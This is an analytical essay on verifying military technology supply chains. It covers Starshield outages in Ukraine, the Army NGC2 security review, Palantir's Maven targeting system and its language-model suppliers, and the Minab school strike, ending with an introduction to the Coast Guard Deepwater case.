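The disruption returned less than three weeks later. On 12 November Zelensky wrote that units along the entire front line and in occupied territory were recording "systematic speed restrictions" rather than random errors. A Ukrainian official told Ravid that the restrictions had begun three days earlier, affecting 10% of missions on the first day and 50% on the second, and that on the third "100% of the missions fail".

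The 100% figure is hard to interpret because the official gave no number of missions and did not say which kinds counted. Denys Sienik, Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington, said the system shut down when drones flew faster than 100 mph, so slower drones should have kept their links. Either the 100% covers only fast drones, or the failure went beyond a speed cap. Fast drones still matter a great deal, because Russia's Geran-5 jet drones can reach 600 km/h, according to Katola (2026) in *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*.

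SpaceX told reporters the same day, "This is false. There has been no change." Semblen's *Zelensky Reports Renewed Starshield Disruptions in Ukraine*, a digest of press coverage, describes the exchange over the next week. On 13 November Zelensky said SpaceX had told the Defence Ministry that it was imposing no restrictions and that the problem was technical, but he did not believe it. On 18 November Musk said in New York that "nothing has changed" and that Zelensky was lying.

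SpaceX's public and private statements are only loosely consistent. A technical fault would presumably have changed something about the service, unless the company meant only that it had made no deliberate changes. According to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine* (2026), Kyiv still had no further explanation on 15 November of why the limits persisted in occupied territory.

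In the Pentagon's main public statement, on 20 October, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Washington had issued no orders and revoked nothing, and that the provider could make such decisions under its terms of service, according to h.ua's *Обмеження Starshield і Starlink для України* (2026). When the problem came back, the Pentagon did not immediately answer Ravid's questions. President Trump said on 16 November, "I haven't heard that," according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says He Has Not Heard of Ukraine's Reported Starshield Limits* (2026).

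On 20 November, Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wrote to Musk that he understood SpaceX had restored some of the service. He asked exactly which areas of Ukraine had service and which did not.

### Four explanations

The explanation with the most detailed reporting is that the US government ordered the disruption. In October two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order had come from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). They said Pentagon leaders had received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed, but did not say who had made the decision or carried it out. A senior Ukrainian official said Washington had given Kyiv the same explanation. This account is consistent with Musk's public statement that the US government owns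 and controls Starshield systems and that the military or the president decides any limits.

A senior US official said only that the president had never made such a request. Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further and said that nobody in the White House had ordered a slowdown, according to UNN's *Ukraine does not have access to Starshield* (2026).

CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* instead attributed the October restrictions to Musk's own decision, also citing unnamed sources. Both reports may be right. If an official asked for a slowdown and Musk chose to comply, one source could have described the request and another the choice.

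The timing does little to show whether Washington or the company was behind the limits. In October Washington was pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and in November the limits coincided with a meeting between Trump's envoys and Vladimir Putin. Ukrainian officials took this as evidence of political pressure. The timing does suggest a motive, but a company that wanted to please the administration would have had the same motive at the time.

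Hegseth raised another possible explanation, the contract terms. Musk says that customers may not use commercial Starlink for offensive military action. Rubio said that Ukraine had asked for Starshield for long-range strikes inside Russia and did not have it. These statements suggest that SpaceX may have been treating some Ukrainian terminals as commercial accounts, with commercial limits, while Ukraine believed that it had the military package, but this is conjecture and nobody in the dispute has confirmed it. Himes argues that SpaceX had no right to act alone because the government bought the service under a contract, and the service's use of commercial satellites does not authorize SpaceX to change it.

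The last possible explanation is a technical fault. The White House called the October disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield for Ukraine, sources say* (2026), and SpaceX gave Ukraine a similar explanation in November. Hardware failure is unlikely, because the cut-off came at a round number of miles per hour and, in October, spared civilian terminals. But software can apply a limit by mistake, for example if an update puts accounts on the wrong service plan. Such a mistake is harder to believe the second time, though faults do recur after incomplete repairs.

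In a letter to the White House on 23 October, Silicon Valley's members of Congress presented two possibilities, that a contractor had made the decision independently or that Trump had directed it (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). The letter left out the possibility of a fault, a standing contract rule, or an order from another official.

### Records that would tell them apart

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show |
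|---|---|---|
| Network configuration history, covering speed limits, service areas and account types | SpaceX | Whether a setting changed, when, for which terminals, and who or what changed it |
| Fault reports and repair records | SpaceX | Whether engineers treated the cap as a bug, and what they did about it |
| Logs from terminals and drones | Ukraine's forces; SpaceX probably has the network's side of the same connections | The speed, place and time of each lost link |
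| The contract, the terms of service and any orders under them | The US government and SpaceX | Whether SpaceX could limit the service without an order, and who could give one |
| Messages about Ukraine's service | The White House, the Pentagon and SpaceX, each for its own | Whether anyone asked for a slowdown, and when |

None of these records would be enough alone. The contract would show what SpaceX was entitled to do, but not what it did. A configuration history might show that an engineer lowered a limit at 23:40 on 13 October, but not who had asked for it. The government explanation would look strong if a message from the Pentagon had arrived at 22:00, while the fault explanation would look strong if the only entry were an automatic update.

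Investigators therefore need records from several holders, and so far they have had trouble getting them. Himes wrote that his staff had asked SpaceX for a briefing several times without a substantive response. Shaheen and Coons told Musk on 13 November to preserve all documents about the two services in Ukraine. According to Semblen, the request covers records since 1 September and sets a 30 November deadline for written confirmation. The start date is sensible because investigators need the normal settings for comparison. Senators have also asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, and that office can subpoena a contractor's documents.

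### Finding a failure and explaining it

Ukraine could narrow down why a link dropped by flying the same drone at 150 km/h and 170 km/h, with a Starshield terminal and then a civilian one, near the front and then 300 kilometres behind it. If only the Starshield terminal fails, and only at the higher speed near the front, Russian jamming and a broken satellite are unlikely causes. A more likely cause is a setting that applies to certain accounts in certain places. Ukraine's reports already provide some of this evidence, since civilian terminals escaped the October cap and the November complaints concerned the front line and occupied territory.

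The flights could not show who had chosen the setting, because a White House order, a decision by Musk, a contract rule or a faulty update could each produce the same cut-off at 161 km/h. Further flights would only measure the cut-off more precisely. To find the cause, Ukraine needs SpaceX's records.

The cause of the disruption matters even to a customer who cares only about performance. Engineers can fix a bad update and test the repair. If the cause was an instruction, a successful test flight on 24 October is weak evidence about the service on 12 November, because somebody can give the instruction again. A customer who doesn't know whether the cause was an update or an instruction cannot estimate how reliable the network will be next month.

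The same gap would distort a test of targeting software. If an AI tool had been identifying targets in video from these drones, its results would probably have worsened in mid-October, and a tester who saw only its output might blame the model. Ukraine's own logs of the lost links would let the tester exclude those flights and avoid the most obvious error. In a single-supplier chain, though, the supplier's records might be the only way to tell whether the network had dropped the video or the software had failed to request it.

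Formal ownership does not solve the verification problem. Musk says the government controls Starshield, while Hegseth says the provider could make the decision. The government pays for the service under the contract, but it has not produced a record that settles the question. The planned Backbone network will improve the Pentagon's position only if its own staff can see each configuration change as it happens.

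### Workarounds and rival networks

Other governments reacted mainly to the risk of a cut-off. Nerozzi (2026) described their worry in early November in *Allies fear relying on US after Starshield disruption showed 'kill switch' threat*. One ally responded, "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it," as quoted by Tucker (2026) in *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine's Starlink outage, experts say*. By 1 December Ukraine was finding workarounds and its NATO allies wanted their own networks, according to Tucker and Lawrence (2026) in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*. Ukraine's Starshield contract expires around mid-2027.

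If a drone had links to two networks and lost only one, its operators could rule out most faults in the drone and any jamming that affects both networks. They would detect a cap within minutes and could keep flying, but they still would not know who had imposed the cap. A small interceptor may also have no room for a second terminal.

Renting capacity from a different company would move the problem to that company. Eutelsat, the European operator of the OneWeb satellites, would hold OneWeb's configuration records just as SpaceX holds Starshield's. Eutelsat also partly depends on SpaceX. According to news published alongside SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026), 32 replacement OneWeb satellites were due to launch on a SpaceX rocket on 30 November. Starlink has more than 11,000 satellites, so no rival is likely to match its coverage soon.

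A network that an ally owns and operates itself comes closest to solving both problems, because the ally would hold the configuration history. If several governments owned the network, a similar dispute could arise over which of them had ordered a limit. They would need to agree in advance that all of them could read the change log.

Doing without the link also makes checking harder. A drone that steers itself for the last few kilometres would not be affected by a speed cap on its terminal. But if it sends nothing back and destroys itself on impact, its operators have no record of what it saw or why it chose its target.

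## The US Army's command network and its 2025 security review

In September 2025 a US Army official found that a new battlefield network kept no record of its users' actions. Ukraine, by contrast, lacked the records it needed because SpaceX held them. The Army official could refuse the network permission to operate, and within a month the Army said that most of the faults were fixed.

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) network pools data from older systems that each handled one job, such as artillery, logistics or airspace, and shared data badly. Soldiers read the pooled data on tablets, and AI tools can sort it. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) describes four layers. The transport layer consists of radios, satellite links and other connections, and the infrastructure layer consists of computers and cloud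 storage. The data layer combines the data into a common source, and the application layer holds the programs people use. In a targeting chain, the transport layer serves as the relay layer, while the data and application layers provide decision support. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, who directs the Army's work on future command systems, told The Washington Times (2025) that commanders need these data feeds "to be able to speed up a kill chain".

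On 18 July 2025 the Army announced an 11-month, $99.6 million other transaction agreement with a team led by Anduril, which makes drones and battlefield software. The team also included Govini, Palantir, Microsoft, Striveworks, Instant Connect Enterprise and Research Innovations (Govini, 2025). It was to equip the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado with a prototype of all four layers. Soon afterwards the Army paid Lockheed Martin to build a different data layer for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii.

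NGC2 is a borderline case of a single-supplier chain. Anduril makes the central data software and some of the computers, and integrates the whole system for the 4th Division, but many of the other parts come from other companies, including L3Harris, which supplies most of the Army's communications equipment.

### What the Army's reviewer found

On 5 September, seven weeks after the announcement, Gabriele Chiulli signed an internal memo about the prototype. Chiulli was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer and the prototype's authorizing official, the person who decides whether a system may run on military networks and accepts any remaining risk. Army policy treats this as a personal responsibility. The U.S. Army's *Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves* (2025), which covers corps networks, lets an official's representative do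 the daily work but not decide on risk.

A separate acquisition office ran NGC2, so Chiulli was managerially independent of the programme and its vendors, but was still part of an Army that wanted the system quickly.

The review's main finding was that the Army could not "verify that the software itself is secure". It also could not control who saw what or see what users were doing. Stone (2025) also reported, in the Reuters article *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, that anyone with an account could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. A supply clerk, for example, could have read a classified target list.

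The system also did not log users' actions, so nobody could have shown afterwards that the clerk had read the list or which operator had accepted the cargo plane's "military transport" label.

Chiulli's last main concern was that the platform hosted other companies' software before the Army had assessed its security. One application had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. The larger counts may overstate the risk because automated scanners often flag harmless code, but the applications were already on the platform before anyone had finished checking which flags were dangerous.

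Chiulli concluded that an enemy might gain "persistent undetectable access" and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". Chiulli also criticized the pace of the work in the memo. Pomerleau, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes Chiulli's impression of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

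### The replies from the companies and the Army

The memo became public at the start of October, when the trade publication Breaking Defense obtained a copy. Anduril told Reuters that it had already addressed the concerns in the "normal process" of development, and that the report "reflects an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program". The point about timing is reasonable, because Chiulli had reviewed a very early prototype and four weeks had passed, but Anduril's reply was not a denial of the faults.

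A Palantir spokesperson said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." That may well be true, but it covers only one component of the system. The missing access controls and logs are faults of the whole system, and the press reports do not show which company should have supplied them. Palantir's shares fell 7.5% that day.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, responded for the Army. In a statement quoted by Collins (2025) in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, he said that streamlined procedures had let his office quickly identify the vulnerabilities and help the programme office and the vendor sort and mitigate them. He then told Reuters that many issues had been fixed within weeks or days, and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities that its developers were working on.

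According to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*, Army officials also said that the fixes had allowed the Ivy Sting exercise to go ahead without delay on 15 September, ten days after the memo. Engineers can switch on logging or restrict accounts in that time, but they would struggle to assess more than 600 flagged vulnerabilities in three applications. The Army may have removed those applications or accepted the risk for the exercise, but its public statements don't make clear which.

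### Whether anyone outside checked the fixes

Garciga's office sat outside the programme, so its assurance is more credible than the vendors'. But the office found the faults, helped to fix them and then told the press that they were fixed. Under separation of duties, somebody else would retest the system. If anyone did so that autumn, the Army has not published the result.

A remark from October 2025 suggests that the access problem was not fully solved. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* quotes Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, a senior Army network officer, as saying of attribute-based access control, "We really want to achieve that." This method grants access according to a user's characteristics and the labels on the data. But Rey may have been describing a goal for all the Army's data, and NGC2 could already have had simpler access limits.

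The evidence for third-party applications is better. Onebrief's *Foundation for Modern Mission Command* (2026) describes how the company's military planning software was approved. Onebrief submitted scans of its running software and its code. A cybersecurity service provider and staff from the 4th Division reviewed the results, and then the authorizing official approved the application. The account is promotional and Onebrief supplied the scans, but people outside the company reviewed the application before it entered the system. In September, applications had not always received such a review.

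By August 2026 the Army was describing this as its normal practice. Every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, an Army official told reporters, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). In recent testing, monitoring tools had detected unusual behaviour in one application and quarantined it automatically. Army Cyber Command had also spent a year assessing the system's defences alongside the tests. The command is the closest thing to an outside checker of the fixes because it is separate from the programme, but it is still part of the Army, and it gave its findings to the developers without publishing them.

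The Army Test and Evaluation Command reported on the exercises. *Army Modernization* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, summarizes the Command's report on an Ivy Sting exercise held in January and February 2026, which left a review of system vulnerabilities for future tests. GAO's own audit covered the programme's schedule and cost. Congress wanted the National Security Agency to certify NGC2's encryption, which would be an outside check on one part of the system.

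Rival companies could have been another source of criticism, since they understand the technology and gain from exposing faults. But according to Breaking Defense's *Army official to industry*, Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, called vendors' negativity on Capitol Hill "a non-starter" and asked them to bring concerns to the Army instead. His reason was that doubt in Congress slows delivery to soldiers. As a result, Congress hears less from people who might know about a fault.

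### The choice of Anduril in June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer for all of NGC2. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), the layer combines Anduril's Lattice software with Foundry, a data platform from Palantir, Maven's developer. A third company, Raft, supplies registries of the available data and tools that convert it between formats.

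The Army gave no price because the work falls under a ten-year agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026) describes this as a licensing agreement that lets the Army pick Anduril's software and hardware as needed. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by late 2032, and its secretary wants to move faster.

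Lockheed Martin still leads the work at the 25th Division, but it will now help install Anduril's data layer there. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that Anduril hoped to finish the change by the end of the year. A single data layer is easier to secure, and the Army doesn't have to make two designs work together.

Relying on a single design also removes a useful check. With two designs in service, the Army could have run the same recorded exercise through both and investigated any differences in the results. If a conversion tool dropped the time from an aircraft's position report, every application would show an old position as current. NGC2 has more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, but their agreement would provide very little independent confirmation of the position, because they would all be reading the same faulty report.

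### What the Army controls and what the vendors control

| Matter | The Army's part | The vendors' part |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Approves a base document and an annex for each layer | Propose products that meet them |
| Interfaces between layers | Approves them and requires them to be non-proprietary | Build the software on either side |
| Data layer | Oversees it through a programme manager | Anduril leads, with Palantir and Raft |
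| Applications | Commanders set the priorities | Anduril and Lockheed Martin tailor them for each division |
| Approval to operate | Authorizing officials decide | Supply scans, fix faults and write updates |
| Data rights | Terms not announced | Terms not announced |

Non-proprietary interfaces are the Army's best protection against dependence on one company. In a draft solicitation reproduced by HigherGov, the Army called for independent layers joined by "Government approved, non-proprietary APIs", meaning published rules for how programs exchange data. If Anduril follows these rules, the Army can replace an application or, in principle, the data layer itself. Testers could also use the same interfaces for black-box testing, without Anduril having to build separate ones.

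The public record is weakest on data rights, the terms that decide who may use, copy and share the data and the software's technical details. The Army did not mention them in either of its two announcements about Anduril's role. Its rights under the other transaction agreements for the prototypes depended on what it negotiated. If the Army did not have the right to give raw data and logs to an outside laboratory, a tester could use open interfaces to see how the system responds, but not why.

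The Army still decides whether systems may operate, but its approval may cover less than it seems to. In October 2025 Garciga said that the Palantir cloud service on which NGC2 relies could soon receive a "continuous authority to operate". Under this arrangement, officials approve how a vendor builds and tests its updates, and the vendor can then release them without a new approval each time. This is a sensible way to get security patches out quickly, but it leaves much of the checking of any particular version to the vendor.

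The approving official may change too. A July 2025 Army policy lets corps commanders act as authorizing officials for their own networks, and I Corps is next in line for NGC2. If the policy applies, a commander who badly wants the system could be the one who accepts its risks. That commander would still be independent of Anduril, but would have a stronger interest in approving the system than Chiulli had.

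### The value of an early review

The Army's older WIN-T network shows the risk of late outside review. Fortune (2016) reported that outside experts still considered the $12 billion mobile communications system vulnerable to hackers, though soldiers were already using it in Iraq and Afghanistan. Johns Hopkins University and the Army Research Laboratory had reviewed it only after government overseers criticized its security for years.

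Chiulli reviewed NGC2 when it was a prototype for one division. Equipping that division with the full system was to cost over $1 billion, so correcting a basic fault would have been far more expensive if it had been found after the Army had equipped several more divisions. Anduril's description of a normal process implies that it might have added logs and access controls without the memo, but the Army would then have had to rely on the company's own assurance that it had done so.

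Chiulli had access to the evidence and the power to withhold something the vendors needed, both of which Ukraine lacked in its dispute with SpaceX. A reviewer with access but no such power could have written the same memo and seen the exercise go ahead unchanged. The public had neither, and learned of the faults only because someone leaked the memo.

### What a security review leaves out

Security reviewers check who can get into a system, what they can do there and whether the code has known weaknesses. Targeting accuracy is a separate question. Software can pass every scan and still mislabel a civilian cargo plane as a military transport every time it appears. Access controls make it harder for an intruder to plant a false track, but they don't measure how often the software is wrong.

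The Army's published evidence on performance is mostly about speed. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) credits NGC2 with letting soldiers attack more targets in less time. Anduril described 26 live artillery missions in which crews using its software fired "in seconds" while crews with older equipment struggled with delays. Neither account gives a rate of wrong targets.

In July 2026, about 10,000 soldiers took the system into the Mojave Desert for a large exercise. It exposed faults that a code scan would not have found and that probably affect accuracy more directly than those in the memo. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports soldiers' accounts that connections failed fairly often and that some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed. Some soldiers cooled overheated antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

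The same exercise offered a good chance to measure accuracy, because the opposing force was also American and the Army could record its vehicles' true positions. Testers could compare those positions with what NGC2 showed, count the vehicles it missed, misplaced or mislabelled, and repeat the comparison with poor connections and after each major update. The Army Test and Evaluation Command or the Pentagon's operational test office could do this work. The Pentagon office is further from the programme, but Defence Secretary Hegseth cut it sharply in 2025.

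## Palantir's Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main targeting software. A government agency has produced its detection models, outside firms such as Anthropic have supplied its language models, and its data comes from well over a hundred sources. Palantir, a data analytics company, builds the platform that connects them. Because Palantir supplies only the decision-support layer, no single firm supplies all of Maven. But anyone checking one of the models needs to know its inputs and outputs, and both pass through Palantir's software.

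The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. The war with Iran sped up Maven's spread. A senior Pentagon official said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

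### From an image to a strike order

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the software brings together drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Analysts once gathered this material by hand from separate systems. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, estimated that this took 97% of their time.

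A computer-vision model then scans the video. Such models were trained on millions of labelled images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). If the model recognises the launcher, a yellow box appears around it on the operator's screen. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. An analyst can confirm or correct the label.

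Once an operator selects the launcher, planners can work on it as a target in the same software. A recommendation tool proposes aircraft and weapons, and planners compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. They can then order the strike through Maven and watch the result on its video feeds.

Staff also use language models to summarise documents, ask questions in plain English, find patterns in thousands of detections and draft courses of action. Maven accesses the models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets staff build their own AI assistants without writing code.

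Some of Maven's output no longer passes through an analyst. Tom's Hardware reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. Testers have no analyst corrections to compare with the model's labels for those products.

| Part | Supplier | What a tester of that part would need |
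|---|---|---|
| Sensors and other data feeds | Many separate programmes | The original image or signal, and its time |
| Computer-vision models | The government; NGA produced them from 2022 | The image, the raw label and confidence score, and the model version |
| Data platform, map interface and planning tools | Palantir | What the platform passed to each model and what it showed the operator |
| Connection to language models | Palantir | The instructions and documents that went with each question |
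| Language models | Anthropic's Claude, and by June 2026 SpaceX's Grok | The model version and its full answer |

### Testing one model inside another firm's platform

The government can test its own vision models separately from the platform, using its own images. This is an advantage over the SpaceX chain, but the results might not match what operators see. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 launchers, and the platform hides detections below a certain confidence score, so only 75 appear on screen. A tester who sees only the screen would blame the model for 25 misses, when it missed 10 and the display setting hid the other 15.

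Language models are harder to test separately, because their answers depend on the documents and instructions that the platform supplies. A laboratory could test the commercial version of Claude without learning how it performs on Iranian site reports that Maven selected. Testing on classified data also requires secure computers, which the Pentagon is short of. Its research officials say they cannot train models on such data in commercial data centres, and an outside tester would probably face the same limit.

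Having several model suppliers should help expose faults, but Palantir's platform handles every prompt and response, while a model developer may see little of what happens on a classified network. The government could correct this imbalance by exporting complete records to its own storage. CSIS does not cover whether the government's contracts allow that.

A shared platform also makes some tests easier, such as giving two language models the same question and documents and comparing their answers. This would be difficult if each model had its own software. But both models would read the same records, so their agreement would not show that the records were up to date.

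Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Moving detections between those systems by hand was slow and must have caused mistakes, but a mismatch between two systems could also alert someone to an error.

### Replacing Claude

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and Claude ran Maven's language features into 2026. Then, in a contract dispute, the Pentagon wanted the right to "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which required military vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products, and President Trump told agencies to stop using it within six months.

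Anthropic challenged the label in court. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that a federal judge permanently blocked it in August. Even if the ruling stands, it would only lift a prohibition, and the Pentagon could still choose other models.

The ban on Claude was hard to carry out. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitted that the department was "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply turn on another model. Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware thought removing Claude from classified networks could take up to 18 months, three times as long as the president allowed.

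It is also unclear when Maven began using models other than Claude. In the spring, CSIS wrote that Claude had powered Maven's language features to date and that it did not know which rivals would join. But in his June declaration, Stanley credited Grok with a part in the same war. Both could be true if Grok was used in a part of Maven that CSIS's sources did not know about.

Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic, meaning that it works with many language models. This makes it easier to connect a new model, but the new model may still behave differently in ways that affect later steps. Suppose Maven uses Claude to summarise a site's file and enter the date of the latest evidence. When the date is unclear, Claude leaves it blank, and the software sends the file to an analyst. A replacement model might write equally good summaries but fill in unclear dates with the date the file was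 last saved. The software would then no longer send those files to an analyst, and a test of the summaries would not detect the loss of this safeguard.

For this reason, replacing the model calls for a new test of the whole chain. Testers would rerun stored cases through the old and new models and check which files went to reviewers, what the operators saw and what they decided. Operators need testing too because they may have learned where Claude tends to go wrong, which could mislead them when they use its successor. Repeating all of this for every small update would be too slow. Rerunning the stored cases automatically takes much less work, and the full trial with operators could wait for a change of model.

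### From an intelligence agency to the AI office

The body that would have to order such a test changed in 2026. Since 2022 NGA had produced the vision models, while the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, paid for the licences and managed the text functions. On 9 March Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that gave CDAO oversight of the whole system within 30 days. The memo also directed that Maven become a programme of record by the end of September, making it a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. That status would provide "stable funding and resourcing", according to the memo as quoted in Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

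One office can now examine the vision models, platform and language models together, which was awkward when the work was split between two offices. But the split also let each office question the other's work, because neither was responsible for everything.

CDAO is also Maven's chief promoter. Its head, Stanley, told a conference in September, "we're developing those algorithms, we're pushing them out", and called the result "magic on the battlefield". His office is extending Maven to logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

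According to heise online's *Palantir*, Stanley has described a way of testing AI systems in which developers aim for about 80% success at first, give the system to soldiers, and improve it after hearing "how badly" it did. So the office that builds and promotes the software also gathers the evidence on how well it works. The Army, which now manages the contracts, could demand test data from Palantir, but managing a contract is a different job from judging accuracy. Accounts of the memo from CSIS, heise online and Tom's Hardware name no independent tester, although the Pentagon may have assigned one without announcing it. The Pentagon's operational test office is the obvious candidate, but Hegseth has halved its staff.

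Soldiers are good judges of whether software is useful under pressure, but they are poorly placed to measure its errors. An operator can report a yellow box drawn wrongly around a bus, but not a hidden launcher that both the software and the operator missed. If a strike destroys the wrong building, the video afterwards still shows a successful hit.

### What the published figures measure

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Whitworth said that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If those 20 people split 1,000 recommendations between them and reviewed them all in an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each one. CSIS says that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but its evidence covers only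 speed and staffing.

Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures cover only tanks and an old version of the software. CSIS says that performance has improved dramatically since then but gives no newer accuracy rate.

The snow result is still useful because it shows how much an average can hide. If a tenth of the test images showed snow, and Maven got 30% of those right, its overall score would fall only from 60% to 57%. A buyer who saw only the average would not know that a unit fighting in snow would have software that was wrong 70% of the time.

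Two other numbers are easy to misread. Tom's Hardware attributes to CSIS research a figure of 25% for "error propagation" in AI-assisted targeting under variable conditions. The article doesn't explain which system the figure describes, what counted as an error or what varied, so it is weak evidence about Maven. Stanley's 80% was a target for new AI systems in general, and heise online's account doesn't define success.

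The only figure CSIS gives for the language models is an unnamed official's estimate that they make targeting five times faster. A measure of accuracy might instead be how often a summary leaves out a fact that should stop a strike.

### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American strike with two cruise missiles killed 157 people there, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

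Investigators outside the Pentagon could establish much of what happened from sources unrelated to Maven. Air Force Times reported that satellite images showed the school building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Amnesty International (2026) found the school still walled off in an image from December 2025, with people standing in front of it. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that the school had its own website. Video captured a Tomahawk missile hitting buildings nearby. This evidence leaves little doubt that the building was a school.

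None of it could explain why the school was on a target list. That required the military's internal records, and what the public knows about them comes mostly from unnamed officials. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, reports that Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated information. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published in The Decoder, summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the systems did not communicate.

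CNN added that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, and two sources said they did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. If so, the software correctly flagged the outdated intelligence and people overrode the warnings.

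Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed target lists that people had compiled over decades. They said the military mainly used AI for unknown or moving targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reported that Claude had apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target. By October, Bloomberg's sources were saying that Maven had included the site in its first-day recommendations, and that some Central Command staff had trusted them too much. EconoTimes, which relayed the report, noted that the Pentagon had not published its findings and that AI's role remained unresolved.

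These accounts may be compatible. People could have put the compound on the list years ago, and Maven could then have recommended it because the stored record still listed it as a military facility. In that case, the AI did not invent the target, but it quickly passed on an old mistake and lent it some authority. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it publicly.

Testing the vision models would not have caught this error. A model could have outlined every building in Minab correctly while the record of what one building was for was wrong. Comparing new satellite images with old ones might have revealed the wall and the separate entrance. Albergotti reports that reviewers could request such a comparison by computer, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Planting out-of-date records in an exercise and counting how many reach the strike list would better test the whole chain.

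To determine Maven's part in the strike, investigators would need the history of the site's target record, the warnings and the names of those who dismissed them, Maven's recommendations for that day, and a log of what each operator saw and approved. The military inquiry presumably had access to most of this. In April, according to Egypt Independent, its findings reached Central Command, whose own coordinates were in question. An official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and needed further study.

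Congress has had little success in getting the results. Three of the House Democrats who wrote to the Pentagon in March called its reply "completely unacceptable" (Rep. Crow's office, *Crow, Jacobs, Ansari Blast Unacceptable Response from DoD on Civilian Harm*, 2026). In July senators demanded the complete, unredacted investigation in a letter published by Sen. Schiff's office (2026). A Senate defence bill would withhold much of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon hands over its civilian harm investigations (WOKV, 2026). On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections, and a week later the Pentagon had still not set a release date.

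## The Coast Guard's Deepwater programme

The Pentagon has kept its findings on Minab secret, but the records of an older procurement failure, the US Coast Guard's Deepwater programme, are mostly public. Audits, sworn testimony and a shipyard's internal emails show who certified each part of a faulty boat and who could have checked. The programme did not involve AI, but one team of companies both chose and built the equipment, and the Coast Guard often had only that team's assurance that the equipment met the contract.

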